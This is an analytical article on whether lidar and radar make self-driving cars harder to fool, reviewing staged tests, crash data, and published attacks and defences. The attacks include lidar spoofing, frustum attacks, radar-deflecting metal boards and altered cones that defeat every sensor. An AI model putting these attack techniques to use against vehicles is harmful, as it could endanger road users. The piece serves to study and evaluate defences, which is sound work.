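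The number of trials was also small. A car that passes 60 percent of such hazards in the long run has a 23 percent chance of passing at least five out of six, if the outcomes are independent. With 36 cars in the test, several ordinary ones could score that high by luck. The chance that both Teslas would do so is lower, about 5 percent, although two cars with similar software may succeed or fail together. I would not put much weight on the exact ranking, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that lidar by itself makes a car better at avoiding obstacles.

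The tests compared complete products, each with its own software, brakes and rules for when to act. They did not compare one system with and without lidar, so a Tesla with lidar might have scored even higher. Most of the hazards were visible to a camera, and none of the six was a test of glare, fog or dust.

### A wall painted like a road

Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, gave a more famous demonstration in *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?* (2025). He drove a Tesla Model Y at about 40 mph towards a wall painted to look like the road behind it. The Tesla went through the wall, but a Lexus fitted with lidar stopped in front of it. The Tesla also hit a child-sized dummy in artificial fog and in heavy sprayed water, while the Lexus stopped both times.

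The Tesla was using Autopilot, an older and simpler system than Full Self-Driving. The Lexus was a demonstration car from Luminar, a lidar maker with an interest in the result. The video shows one Tesla crashing through the wall once, which proves that the failure is possible but is not enough to estimate how often it would happen.

Another video maker, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with Full Self-Driving. A Model Y with Tesla's older hardware 3 and version 12 of the software did not stop for the wall, so Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, with the newer hardware 4 and version 13 detected the wall and stopped. This supports the view that better software and cameras can recognise a painted wall without lidar. But the different results could have come from the computer, cameras, software or camera height, which all differed between the two vehicles, or from the light,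 which may have changed between runs.

To repeat the test usefully, testers would drive the same car towards several different paintings many times, in varied light, and change only the software. If the car stopped every time in 20 such runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Why crash counts don't settle the matter

Road crashes would be better evidence than staged tests if the figures were comparable. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, the highest monthly total so far. But the crash rate depends on the distance driven. If the cars covered 500 million miles with the system on, there was one crash every 2.1 million miles, or one every 4.2 million if they covered a billion. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since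 July 2024.

Companies and regulators also count crashes differently. NHTSA's letter includes a crash if Full Self-Driving was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, while Tesla's own safety figures use five seconds. The Standing General Order sets different reporting thresholds for driver assistance and for driverless cars. A company that collects better data can also appear more dangerous because it learns of more crashes. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas a carmaker whose cars have no such connection may never hear about a crash.

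In supervised cars, the figures also depend on the driver. A Tesla drove through cones and flares into a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that the system was on. Even if it was, the crash could have happened because the car failed to detect the closure, failed to notice that the driver was asleep, or both, and lidar could help only with detecting the closure.

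Comparing Tesla with Waymo is even harder because Waymo uses maps, operates in restricted areas and has no drivers in its cars to correct mistakes. Its cars also fail despite carrying lidar.

Even a comparison of otherwise identical cars with and without radar would need many crashes. If radar prevented 20 percent of crashes and both groups drove the same distance, researchers would need about 350 crashes in the group without radar and 280 in the group with it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, NHTSA's visibility investigation had nine crashes when it began its second stage.

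Tesla came close to running such an experiment in 2021, when it sold otherwise similar cars with and without radar. The software changed at the same time, and Tesla later switched off the radar in the older cars, so even complete records from that period would need careful analysis. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any comparisons it made between versions or configurations, and Tesla may ask the agency to keep them confidential.

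## Whether lidar and radar stop the deception

Researchers can't isolate the effect of lidar or radar from crash records, but they can test it more cleanly by staging attacks. They can show the same misleading object to camera-only software and to software that combines sensors, then count how often each fails. They can also deceive the lidar or radar directly, although that usually takes more than a printed sheet.

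### False and missing echoes

A lidar can't identify the source of the light it receives. If someone fires a laser into it at the right moment, it records a point where there is nothing. The timing has to be precise, because an error of 6.7 billionths of a second moves the false point by a metre. A device that catches the lidar's pulse and sends it back late can only create points farther away than itself. To create a nearer one, the attacker has to predict the next pulse, which is possible when a lidar fires in a regular pattern.

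Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* that earlier teams controlled the positions of about 60 false lidar points at a time, and later 200. Those teams had only mild success using a real laser to make software report a false object, so many studies simulate the false points instead. On a road, the attacker would also have to keep the beam on a moving lidar, which spans about a tenth of a degree if it is 10 cm across and 50 m away.

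Lasers can also hide real objects from a lidar. If the lidar keeps only one echo per pulse, a strong false echo can replace the real one. Intense light or electromagnetic interference can also overwhelm the receiver.

Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature, which makes false points much harder to place. Takami Sato and his colleagues tested nine older and newer lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024). The newer protections largely stopped the team from creating false points in a chosen shape. But the team could remove real points on some of the newer units by firing pulses very rapidly, without having to predict the lidar's timing, so a car protected against false obstacles may still miss real ones.

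Radar is difficult to deceive with a transmitter. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, explain that some earlier attacks needed the transmitter and radar synchronised to within a billionth of a second, and others needed a fixed angle and distance between them. Experimenters usually met these requirements by wiring the two devices together or keeping both still, neither of which is possible with a passing car.

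An object that transmits nothing avoids the timing problem. A smooth metal surface reflects radar waves much as a mirror reflects light, so a tilted one can send them away from the receiver. Radar software ignores echoes below a threshold, because otherwise the car would brake for reflections from trees and lamp posts. If a vehicle reflects enough of the radar away, its remaining echo falls below that threshold and the software ignores it. An oddly shaped object can also return accurate lidar points in an arrangement that a network doesn't recognise.

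These attacks on lidar and radar need more equipment or preparation than a sticker does. They work only on cars that have those sensors, so adding one gives an attacker another target. Whether the added sensor makes the car safer overall depends on how the software combines the sensors' readings.

### False points in line with a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues first placed false lidar points without regard to the camera image. Systems that combined lidar and camera data resisted this attack well, and it succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against some of them. The camera image showed empty road, which contradicted the false points, as supporters of sensor fusion would expect.

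The researchers then placed the false points along the line of sight to a real car. A single camera image doesn't show exactly how far away the car is, so false points nearer or farther along that line are still consistent with the image. They called this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a rectangle in an image covers.

Researchers tested eight detection systems, three that used only lidar and five that combined it with a camera, in more than 75 million simulated attacks. All eight were significantly vulnerable. The attacker needed to know roughly where the real car was, but not how the software worked. A random cluster of points worked about as well as an outline of a vehicle, so the attack can tolerate some inaccuracy in the laser.

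Some attacks added a false car, and others made the software miss the real one. In certain fused systems, each object in the image can match only one object in three dimensions, so the false car replaced the real one and the software reported a single car at the wrong distance. The self-driving car may then brake for no reason if that distance is too short, or brake too late if it is too long.

The team also tested sustained sequences of false points, because a tracker might filter out a brief error. In a simulator, these sequences misled Apollo, the open-source driving platform, and affected how it controlled the car. The researchers showed separately that existing equipment could place points in the required region, but did not use a laser to make a full-size car crash.

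### Fused systems that inherit the camera's error

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of camera-only and fused software in *Fusion Is Not Enough*. They tested six networks that combine cameras with lidar and one, BEVFormer, that uses only cameras. They used data from nuScenes, a public collection of real driving recordings. They added a printed pattern to the camera images and left the lidar data unchanged, since a flat sheet barely alters an object's shape.

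In one test, the pattern was on the object the attacker wanted to hide, and the table gives confidence scores for that object. In another, the pattern lay on the road, and the table gives each network's overall accuracy in detecting everything nearby. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

| Network | Hidden object, before | With pattern on object | Overall accuracy, before | With pattern on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
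| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |
| TransFusion (fused) | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| BEVFusion-MIT (fused) | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU (fused) | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| Average of all six fused networks | 0.728 | 0.156 | – | – |

Fusion helped only a little when the pattern was on the object. The score fell by 90 percent for the camera-only network and by 79 percent on average for the fused ones. A car that discarded detections scoring below 0.3 would miss the object with either type of network. The lidar still measured the object correctly, but the fused networks combined those measurements with misleading image features before producing a detection.

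The pattern on the road reduced the accuracy of both versions of BEVFusion but barely affected the camera-only network or the other four fusion networks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to differences in which parts of the image influence each network. Most networks were sensitive mainly to changes on the objects themselves, while the two BEVFusion networks were sensitive to changes across the whole scene.

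However, the camera-only network, BEVFormer, was far less accurate to begin with. BEVFusion-MIT lost more accuracy in the attack but still scored 0.553, slightly better than BEVFormer's 0.519 without a pattern.

Cheng and colleagues also photographed a staged scene with and without a printed pattern, placing pedestrians to match lidar data that had already been recorded. They substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames and kept the original lidar data. With the pattern, the pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The pattern still worked after being printed and photographed, but no lidar scanned the staged scene and no car had to respond to it.

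All six fused networks combined the sensor data before making their final detections, so the study can't show how well a car would cope if it kept a separate lidar detector and could act on its warnings.

### An object on the roof

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, also found that the camera was the weaker part of a fused system. The researchers, then at Uber's self-driving division, designed an object to sit on a car's roof and inserted it into recorded camera images and lidar scans, so that its shape and colours were consistent in both. They used one design for all the vehicles in a dataset rather than adjusting it for each scene.

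An attack counted as successful if it made the software miss a vehicle it had previously detected or report a new one that wasn't there. On a collection of drives through North American cities, the best design succeeded against a fused detector 49.8 percent of the time. A random object succeeded 9.2 percent of the time, so the design mattered much more than simply having something on the roof.

The researchers then designed objects to mislead only one half of the fused detector. Those targeting the lidar half succeeded 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.6 percent for those targeting the image half. Targeting both halves barely raised the success rate further.

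A detector that used only lidar failed 32.6 percent of the time against an object designed for it. Adding a camera therefore protected the software against lidar attacks but made it more vulnerable to an attacker who could also choose the object's colours. This added vulnerability was much smaller on KITTI, an older and smaller collection of German road scenes, where the corresponding failure rates were 33.2 percent for lidar alone and 34.7 percent for the fused detector.

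The roof object sometimes caused false detections far behind the car. The software combines the sensors by attaching image features to lidar points that appear in the same part of the picture. Two objects can be next to each other in an image but tens of metres apart on the road, so if the alignment is off by a few pixels, the software may attach features from the roof object to distant points. A rotating lidar makes such errors more likely because it scans continuously, whereas the camera captures the scene in an instant.

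### Objects that defeat every sensor

In the experiments by Cheng's and Tu's teams, at least part of the problem was that bad image features overrode good lidar measurements. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to defeat both sensors at once in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. If neither the camera network nor the lidar network detects an obstacle, no rule for combining their detections can recover it.

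The researchers started with ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and searched for changes in shape that would mislead both networks. Shape affects the positions of lidar points as well as the shading and outline in an image. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken. The search required full knowledge of the target software, which came from Apollo and Autoware.

The objects escaped detection more than 91 percent of the time on recorded road scenes. They escaped about 75 percent of the time on average against fused systems that weren't used to design them. The researchers also printed an altered box and drove a lidar-equipped vehicle towards it, and the lidar software missed the box in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature test with both sensors, a printed cone escaped detection at 85 to 90 percent of 20 positions.

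Cao and colleagues then ran Apollo in a driving simulator. It hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. Cones are normally light, but an attacker could fill one with something heavy. *Poster*, a later summary of the work, states that the researchers had informed 31 companies by January 2022 and that 18 had replied and begun investigating.

The attack did not include radar. The same summary suggests that adding radar, or more cameras and lidars in different positions, might make such an object harder to design, but not impossible.

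Zhu and colleagues tested that possibility on a Lincoln with all three sensors. They used small boards with a printed pattern to mislead the camera and a metal surface to mislead the radar, and they positioned the boards to mislead the lidar network. Two drones held the boards near a parked Honda while the Lincoln drove towards it. The boards had a total area of about 0.25 square metres, far less than the rear of a car.

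| Sensor | Car detected without boards | Car detected with boards |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 97% of frames | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| Any of the three | – | 10% |

Zhu and colleagues' result is much stronger evidence against sensor fusion than a successful attack on one sensor would be. They counted the Honda as detected if any sensor's software found it, and it still went undetected in 90 percent of frames. A rule requiring two sensors to agree could not have detected it more often.

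None of the sensors detected the Honda from more than 15 m away, and at 5 to 10 m, at least one detected it in only 24 percent of frames. A car travelling at 30 mph can't stop in that distance, even if it brakes hard. When the team fed the recorded detections into Apollo's planning software, the planned path ended in a collision at both test locations. Without the boards, the planned path stopped 8 m short of the Honda.

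The attack also worked without drones, when the team disguised the boards as an advertisement and part of a roof sign on the Honda itself. The lidar then detected the car in 6 percent of frames, the camera in 1 percent and the radar in 0 percent. The conditions still favoured the attacker, who knew the detection software, could choose the location and tested only at speeds up to 20 mph. Waymo's software is not public, and nobody has published a comparable test on one of its cars.

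Zhu and colleagues also found good evidence for radar. On recorded scenes with simulated radar, they compared their boards with an earlier attack that placed a 3D-printed object on a car's roof. The roof object reduced detection to 1 percent for the camera and 51 percent for the lidar but had no effect on the radar, so a system that accepted a detection from any sensor always found the car. A system that required detections from two of the three sensors would have found it only about half the time, because the camera or lidar would have had to detect the car as well as the radar.

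### Checks that compare the sensors

A car that keeps a separate detector for each sensor can check the detectors' results for contradictions. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the printed pattern misled the fused network, but a separate lidar detector would still have received accurate data.

A fused network can depend heavily on one sensor without this being obvious. Zhu and colleagues measured this dependence by altering objects to mislead one sensor at a time and recording how much the final confidence changed. In BEVFusion, lidar accounted for 81 percent of the effect and the camera for 19 percent. In RRPN, which combines a camera with radar, radar accounted for 99 percent. A method that kept each sensor's detections separate until the end was much more balanced, with 37 percent from lidar, 35 percent from the camera and 28 percent from radar.

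These percentages don't measure how safe a system is from a particular attack. The version of BEVFusion that Zhu and colleagues tested appeared to depend mostly on lidar, but Cheng's team had misled the same version with a pattern seen only by the camera. The two teams used different datasets, and a sensor with a small average influence may still have a large effect when someone designs an input to exploit it.

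One common check projects the lidar's detection onto the camera image and accepts the match if the two boxes overlap enough. The overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a real car is straight ahead at 50 m, and false lidar points make another appear at 45 m. If both boxes have the size of a normal car, their overlap is

(45 / 50)² = 0.81

At 25 m, it would be 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would accept any false distance between about 35 and 71 m. A threshold of 0.8 would narrow the range to 45–56 m but reject more genuine matches, because neither detector's boxes are perfectly accurate. The check can therefore limit a frustum attack but not eliminate it.

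Other checks look for physical contradictions in the lidar data. Laser light can't pass through a solid car, so a program called CARLO treats points directly behind a detected car as a sign that the car isn't real. A real object also leaves a shadow, an area behind it with no points, and ShadowCatcher checks for that shadow. A third program, LIFE, compares lidar data with camera data.

These checks work better against carelessly placed false points than against well-placed ones. Hallyburton and colleagues report that the frustum attack evaded the existing defences because a real car was present in the same direction as the false points. When they rebuilt ShadowCatcher under what they considered realistic assumptions, it also performed worse than its designers had reported.

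A car could detect the objects made by Cao's and Zhu's teams only by comparing its finished detections with the raw measurements, because every detector misses them. A printed cone and a car with two small signs attached both still reflect laser light, so the lidar probably recorded many accurate points that its network failed to recognise. A simple rule against driving into a dense group of points might have stopped the car, but neither team tested one. The radar, by contrast, failed because the metal surface kept its signal from returning.

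### What researchers have not tested

There is little evidence on fused systems. Of the 48 studies of attacks on car perception that Khan and colleagues reviewed in April 2026, only seven concerned fused systems. Two of those dealt with how a car works out its position. The other five were by Hallyburton, Tu, Cao, Cheng and Zhu, each with colleagues.

Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests, and fewer covered a range of weather and light. None examined an attack that gradually degraded a sensor, such as by spoiling a lidar's calibration. Khan and colleagues also found that researchers who defeated one sensor often recommended fusion without testing whether it would stop their attack. Proper tests would need expensive equipment, a closed track and commercial software that companies don't share.

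The review includes a combined attack on a camera and a lidar, but only in simulation. Khan and colleagues pasted pictures of pedestrians into recorded images and added matching clusters of lidar points in the same places. In their example, the software reported a false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene.

This result is weak evidence about fusion, because the pasted data closely resembled what a real pedestrian would produce, and a good detector ought to report a pedestrian when it receives such data. Creating that data with lasers on a road would be the difficult part, and it was not simulated. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that distance, sunlight and the infrared filters on car cameras could all weaken the projected image.

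The software is another problem. Khan and colleagues call their detector a PointPillars fusion model, but elsewhere in the review they list PointPillars among the programs that process lidar points, and Hallyburton and colleagues classify it as lidar-only. Unless Khan and colleagues modified it, the pasted pictures could not have influenced the detection.

### A pedestrian detected in time

Cars with lidar have also failed badly with no attacker involved. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, lidar and radar, and a safety driver was supposed to be watching the road.

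The NTSB found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then some 110 m away, travelling at about 44 mph, and had several times the distance it needed for a hard stop. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crosswalk.

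Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. The sensors had recorded a person moving steadily across the road, but the prediction program treated her as though she had just appeared. If it had kept the old positions, it could have predicted her path without identifying her.

The software did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver had been looking away from the road.

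Sensing worked in this crash, but recognition, prediction and planning all failed, which shows that accurate distances are not enough. The crash doesn't show that cameras alone would have done as well on a dark road, because the radar and lidar detected her first.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls updated the cars' software rather than their sensors, and most concerned what a car did after it had detected something. The first, in February 2024, came after two Waymo cars with the same sensors and software hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted how it would move.

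A few months later, a Waymo with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Its software had given the pole a low "damage score", which underestimated the harm a collision would do. The stored map also lacked the hard edge of the roadway. Waymo recalled 672 cars to correct the score and update the map. The software must have detected the pole to give it a score, so the mistake was in judging the obstacle and planning around it.

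The May 2025 recall is harder to classify. It covered 1,212 cars with older software that could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. A thin chain returns few lidar points, and its radar echo may be weak, so sensor limits could have contributed. But Waymo fixed the problem by updating the software on the same cars, which suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to detect at least some of the barriers. The software most likely failed to recognize them, although planning may have played a part.

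In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could pass stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The school district in Austin had reported about 20 such incidents, some of them after Waymo had begun updating the software. Some cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on, so they had evidently detected it. The cars failed to recognise the signals or misjudged how long to wait, and lidar couldn't have helped with either problem.

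## Whether training and software checks can remove the weakness

Waymo corrected the faults behind its recalls by updating the software on existing cars. If software could also stop patterns, pictures and strange objects from misleading a camera system, the weakness would not be inherent to cameras. Researchers have tried retraining the network, covering parts of the image, checking detections against each other and randomly varying the network. But *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) says there is "still a long way to go" before object detection for driving is robust.

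### Training on attacked images

In ordinary training, engineers adjust a network's weights to make its average loss small. In adversarial training, they try to keep the loss small even after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, adversarial training searches for a harmful change within a set of allowed changes, such as any pattern inside a small square. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, measured against their correct labels. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

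Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, tested this by training a small object detector on stop signs with patches. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 0.562 to 0.539, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table shows how often patches then made the detector miss, mislabel or badly misplace an object. The last column is for the team's own defence, which uses randomly varied detectors.

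| Target of the patch | No defence | Trained on patched stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

The training worked well for stop signs and gave some protection to cars and traffic lights. It gave almost no protection against rectangular patches on people, and square ones succeeded slightly more often than before.

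The formula explains why. Training penalises the network only for errors caused by changes in S, so the network can go on relying on any fragile pattern that those changes don't disturb. In the earlier example of a linear model with 150,528 input values and weights of about 0.001, changing every value by 8/255 shifted the score by at most 4.7. If the right answer leads by 5, no change that faint can overturn it. But a patch covering 5 percent of the image, whose values can each move across the full range, can shift the score by

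150,528 × 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 7.5

The model resists every faint change to the whole image and still fails on a patch.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit in an image classifier trained on pictures overlaid with coloured geometric shapes. The classifier coped with overlays of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not with new colours.

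Lyu and colleagues, who camouflaged the Audi, also retrained their networks with 500 simulated examples of the camouflage. The main network's detection score for the camouflaged car recovered from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its score for normal paint. A smaller version recovered only from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for normal paint. One of the mapping networks scored higher on the camouflaged car than it had on the normal one, which suggests that it had benefited from extra training in the simulator or had learned to recognise the camouflage itself. A determined attacker would next search for a new pattern that fools the retrained networks, but the team did not report trying this.

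### Covering parts of the image

Unlike adversarial training, certified defences come with a proof that they will stop a precisely defined set of attacks. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced one for image classifiers that covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the classifier's answers agree. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described it as the best certified patch defence for classifiers that give each image one label.

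Suppose a picture of a stop sign is a strip of nine cells, and a patch can fill at most two neighbouring cells. Four masks, each three cells wide, are enough to ensure that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. The attacker puts the patch on cells 6 and 7:

| Mask | Cells covered | Patch still visible | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | all of it | speed limit |
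| B | 3–5 | all of it | speed limit |
| C | 5–7 | none | stop |
| D | 7–9 | half | give way |

On a clean picture, the four answers would normally agree and the software would accept them. Here they disagree, so the software tests each minority answer by adding a second mask. It first keeps mask D in place and adds the others in turn. Adding C covers the patch and changes the answer from "give way" to "stop", so the software discards "give way". It then keeps mask C in place and adds the others in turn. The patch is already covered, so every answer is "stop", and the software outputs "stop".

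The guarantee holds only if the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. In that case, no single patch up to the assumed size can make the software give a wrong answer, whatever the patch's pattern or position, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. At least one mask in each round removes the patch, so a wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round or survive the second.

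On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. It could guarantee the right answer for 62.1 percent of the test pictures against a square patch covering 2 percent of the image. Checking the guarantee requires the correct label, so a car can't tell whether it applies to the sign ahead. A sticker can easily cover more than 2 percent of a picture cropped to a sign. No mask could have removed Eykholt's poster without hiding the whole sign.

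The method is also slow. With 36 masks, it runs the network 36 times on a clean picture. If the masked copies give different results, it can take up to 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 runs.

A car also has to find the sign in the scene. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to object detection. The software draws lines across the image, blanks out everything on one side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on what remains. It then adds any object that appears in these partial images but not in the full one. An earlier method could certify only about 10 percent of the objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, even when the patch was small and far from the object. Across the team's tests, ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many.

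ObjectSeeker guarantees that a certified object gets a box with the right label that covers at least a chosen fraction of the object. The box may still be the wrong size, which matters if the car uses the box's size to estimate distance. The guarantee assumes a single patch and doesn't rule out detections of objects that aren't there.

ObjectSeeker is also far too slow for driving. Wu and colleagues found that it took 96.6 times as long as the detector alone. Their detector ran at 66.9 frames a second on a small computer designed for robots and vehicles, so ObjectSeeker would manage about 0.7. At 30 mph, a car would travel 19 m between results. Processing the partial images in parallel would be faster, but would require much more hardware. ObjectSeeker also barely reduced the success of stop-sign patches in their tests, from 72.8 to 65.1 percent for the patch in the table. This is consistent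 with the guarantee, because the patches were on the signs, few of which may have qualified for certification, and the team counted a badly placed box as a failure.

### Checks over time and against the surroundings

A real stop sign doesn't vanish as a car drives towards it. One version of AdROD uses this fact to reduce computation. It normally runs a single detector and tracks each object from frame to frame. If an object disappears without first shrinking or moving out of view, and stays missing for three frames, the software switches on up to ten extra detectors to look for it.

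Wu and colleagues fixed a printed patch to a real stop sign and approached it with a camera on a vehicle. The ordinary detector failed on the sign in 78 percent of frames between 12 and 8 m away, and in every frame between 8 and 4 m. With the tracking check, the failure rate averaged 5.8 percent over the approach. Another test, in a vehicle security competition, used a wide-angle camera on a car moving at 20 km/h. In that test, the check only reduced the patch's success rate from 76 to 35 percent.

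In the team's simulated stopping tests, the car with the check made every stop at speeds up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h, because it had fewer frames in which to establish a track. The check also needs the detector to find the sign at least once, so it can't help if a patch hides the sign from the first frame onward.

Phantoms need a different check, because the software detects an object that isn't real. Nassi and colleagues, who had tested Teslas with projected pedestrians and signs, also built a phantom detector that needs only a camera. Four small networks examine a detected object's brightness, surface, depth and surroundings, and the software combines their results. For example, a pedestrian projected onto a road has the texture of asphalt and no height. In their test, the detector caught 99.4 percent of phantoms without rejecting any real objects. A printed poster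 would be harder to catch, because its brightness and surface look normal in daylight.

Other checks use movement. *AD²* cites a 2023 method that flags an object labelled as a person if it moves like a car. Such a method needs a list of labelled objects, which some end-to-end systems don't produce. It also protects the car only if it can change the steering or braking.

Software can compare the camera's detections with a stored map to catch a missed stop sign, or one that appears in the middle of a motorway. But road crews put up real signs that aren't on the map, so a car can't safely ignore every unmapped sign.

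The detector in *AD²* compares images from three overlapping cameras and across two successive frames. The researchers trained it to recognise three kinds of interference: blur caused by sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic signals, and false objects added to the digital image. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each. The samples were simulated images from one test route. They contained the same kinds of interference as the training data, and the attacker didn't know about the detector.

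The result provides little evidence about stickers and projections. These are physically present in the street, so overlapping cameras and successive frames should show them consistently. This kind of check is better suited to detecting interference with the camera than to detecting a misleading object in front of it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

A car doesn't have to understand every strange scene if it can recognise that a scene is strange and slow down. The software scores how unusual an image is compared with its training data and slows the car when the score passes a threshold. But a car also sees a great many unusual scenes that are harmless.

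The *AD²* study tested a method that learned only what normal images look like. It could partly separate blurred images from clean ones, but it could not separate striped images or those with false objects, and it labelled 99.3 percent of the harmless test images as attacks. CyberDet, a detector trained on examples of the attacks, mislabelled only 2.5 percent of the harmless images, but at 20 frames a second that is still one false alarm every two seconds.

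Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one an hour if errors in successive frames were independent. They aren't, so the real rate would be higher. Even one false alarm an hour is too many if the car brakes hard each time.

*AD²*'s own detector had no false alarms in 1,780 harmless samples. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.17 percent per frame, or one false alarm every 30 seconds. To show a rate below one false alarm per 1,000 hours, testers would need about 216 million harmless frames without one.

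A car can tolerate more false alarms if its response to each is mild. AdROD responds by running more detectors, so a false alarm uses computing time but doesn't affect the passengers. When Wu and colleagues set it to react after one missing frame instead of three, the patch's success rate fell from 5.8 to 3.3 percent, but the extra detectors came on almost every time an object briefly went undetected. Tesla's degradation detection can tolerate fewer false alarms because its warnings go to the driver.

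### When the attacker knows the defence

Designers of a defence usually test it against existing attacks, but an attacker who knows how the defence works can search for a pattern that both misleads the network and evades the defence. *AD²* cites a 2017 study in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. *AD²* argues that such an attack on its own detector would be difficult, because it would require very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals, but leaves the question to future work.

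Some defences fail even when the attack wasn't designed to get around them. Wu and colleagues found that a program that detects and removes suspicious patches cut the success rate of square, noisy patches on people from 58.7 to 12.4 percent, but made no difference to any of four patches on stop signs. Another program suppresses areas of sharp detail, but a patch with smooth textures succeeded slightly more often when the program was used. Lyu and colleagues found that compressing the camera images made their camouflage more effective, lowering the detection score from 0.191 to as little as 0.113.

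AdROD is designed to deny an attacker a fixed target. A generator network uses random numbers to produce ten slightly different detectors and can replace them for every frame. Each detector rearranges small blocks of pixels in its own way before processing the image, and the generator is trained to produce detectors that can interpret the rearranged images. An attacker who knows the whole design still doesn't know which random numbers the car is using, so a pattern has to fool many detectors at once. If it fools only some, their disagreement helps the software recover the object.

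The version that continuously runs all ten detectors reduced the stop-sign patch's success rate from 72.8 to 19.5 percent. It took about 13 times as long as one detector and processed only 5.4 frames a second on the team's computer. The version with the tracking check ran at 68.7 frames a second when it detected nothing wrong and averaged 13.9 during an attack.

The researchers then attacked the continuous version themselves, with access to everything except the random numbers. Their best pattern succeeded 25.7 percent of the time, which is a good result for the defense but probably an optimistic one. When they designed patterns against ten generated detectors instead of two, success fell below the 19.5 percent achieved by an attacker who knew nothing about AdROD. Wu and colleagues explain that one pattern struggles to fool so many detectors. But a well-informed attacker could always use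 the uninformed attacker's pattern, so knowing more should never make the best attack weaker. The search evidently missed better patterns, and another team might find them.

### More data and larger models

Tesla's engineers would object that these experiments use small networks and little data compared with what a company with millions of cars can use. To test how much scale helps, Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 image-recognition models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks included colour shifts, geometric overlays, blur and other corruption, and artistic versions of familiar objects.

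Models with ten times as much training data had an average attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, while models ten times larger had one about 13 points lower. Larger models usually have more training data as well, so the researchers also fitted both factors together:

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(model size)

The increase from 1.2 million to 22 billion images is a factor of about 18,500. According to this formula, that increase alone lowers the success rate by only 2 points. The simpler comparison, which ignores model size, gives a drop of 13 points. Lowering the rate by 10 points through model size alone would require a model about six times larger, which would need roughly six times as much computing for every frame.

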